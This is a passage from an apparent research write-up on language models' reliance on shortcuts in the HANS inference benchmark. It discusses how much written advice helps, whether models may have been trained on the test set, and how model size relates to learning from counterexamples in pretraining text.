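The method helped less with the word-overlap shortcut. It raised accuracy on the half of HANS that contradicts the shortcut by about eight points for Llama 3.1 8B, to 47.5%, and by about five for Qwen 2.5 7B, to 50.3%. Both models still followed the shortcut on about half of those pairs. Written advice can replace counterexamples when the intended rule is as simple as choosing a number, but knowing which rule to avoid is not enough to recognize when one sentence entails another.

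### Could the models have trained on HANS?

HANS has been public since 2019, so a model's training data might include its test pairs or other pairs from the same templates. In that case, a high score wouldn't show that the model had learned a general rule, as McCoy and colleagues demonstrated for BERT in their withheld-template experiments.

It is hard to rule out that an instruction-tuned model has already trained on the dataset used to test it, because developers often combine many existing datasets for tuning. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) note in *Think Twice* that Flan-T5's instruction tuning covered more than 1,800 tasks, including the question-answering dataset SQuAD. T0, a similar model, did not train on SQuAD. A zero-shot test on SQuAD would therefore test only Flan-T5 on a dataset it had trained on. "Zero-shot" only means that the prompt has no demonstrations, so zero-shot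 results on HANS need the same caution.

Madaan and colleagues checked the pretraining data of two models they had trained for contamination by searching for eight-token sequences that appeared in both a test example and the training text. They then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the examples that had little or no overlap. For HANS, they found almost no matching sequences.

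This is good evidence that those two models had not seen many exact copies of the test set. It doesn't cover instruction-tuning data or the training data of other models. The search would also miss new pairs that use the same templates with different nouns. Some HANS sentences are so short that a match would have to run from the premise into the hypothesis, so the search might miss copies with a different layout.

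Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. Llama 3 70B got only 11.1% of the contradicting constituent pairs in HANS right, so it can't have memorized their labels in a usable form. GPT-4's 73.5% on contradicting subsequence pairs is also evidence against complete memorization. Its 100% on contradicting lexical-overlap pairs could come from understanding, familiarity with the templates, or both. New test sets, such as the one in *Beyond Memorization*, avoid much of this problem until they become training data.

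### Counterexamples in the pretraining text

Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, that also allow an unusually clean comparison of size because both were pretrained on the same mixture of two trillion tokens. Any counterexamples in that text were therefore available to both. With four demonstrations in the prompt, the larger model soon scored higher than the smaller one on most of the inference benchmarks, and the smaller one never scored above chance on HANS.

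This fits the idea that larger models learn more from the same evidence. But the smaller model was also at chance on MNLI and SNLI, so it hadn't learned the task at all, even by a shortcut. The released Llama 3.1 8B did better after a full pretraining run, which suggests that more text can partly make up for a smaller size. Progress on HANS was also uneven. The rank correlation between training time and accuracy was 0.32 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger one, where 1 would mean a steady rise.

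Neither model shows what would happen if the relevant evidence were missing from pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, but not which constructions it contained. Researchers could remove passive sentences from a corpus, replace them with an equal amount of other text, and pretrain models of several sizes on both the original and the edited corpus. If the larger models trained without passives lost their lead on HANS passives but kept it on relative clauses, that would mean larger models had been learning from the passives in ordinary text. If they kept both leads, they would be extrapolating from other constructions.
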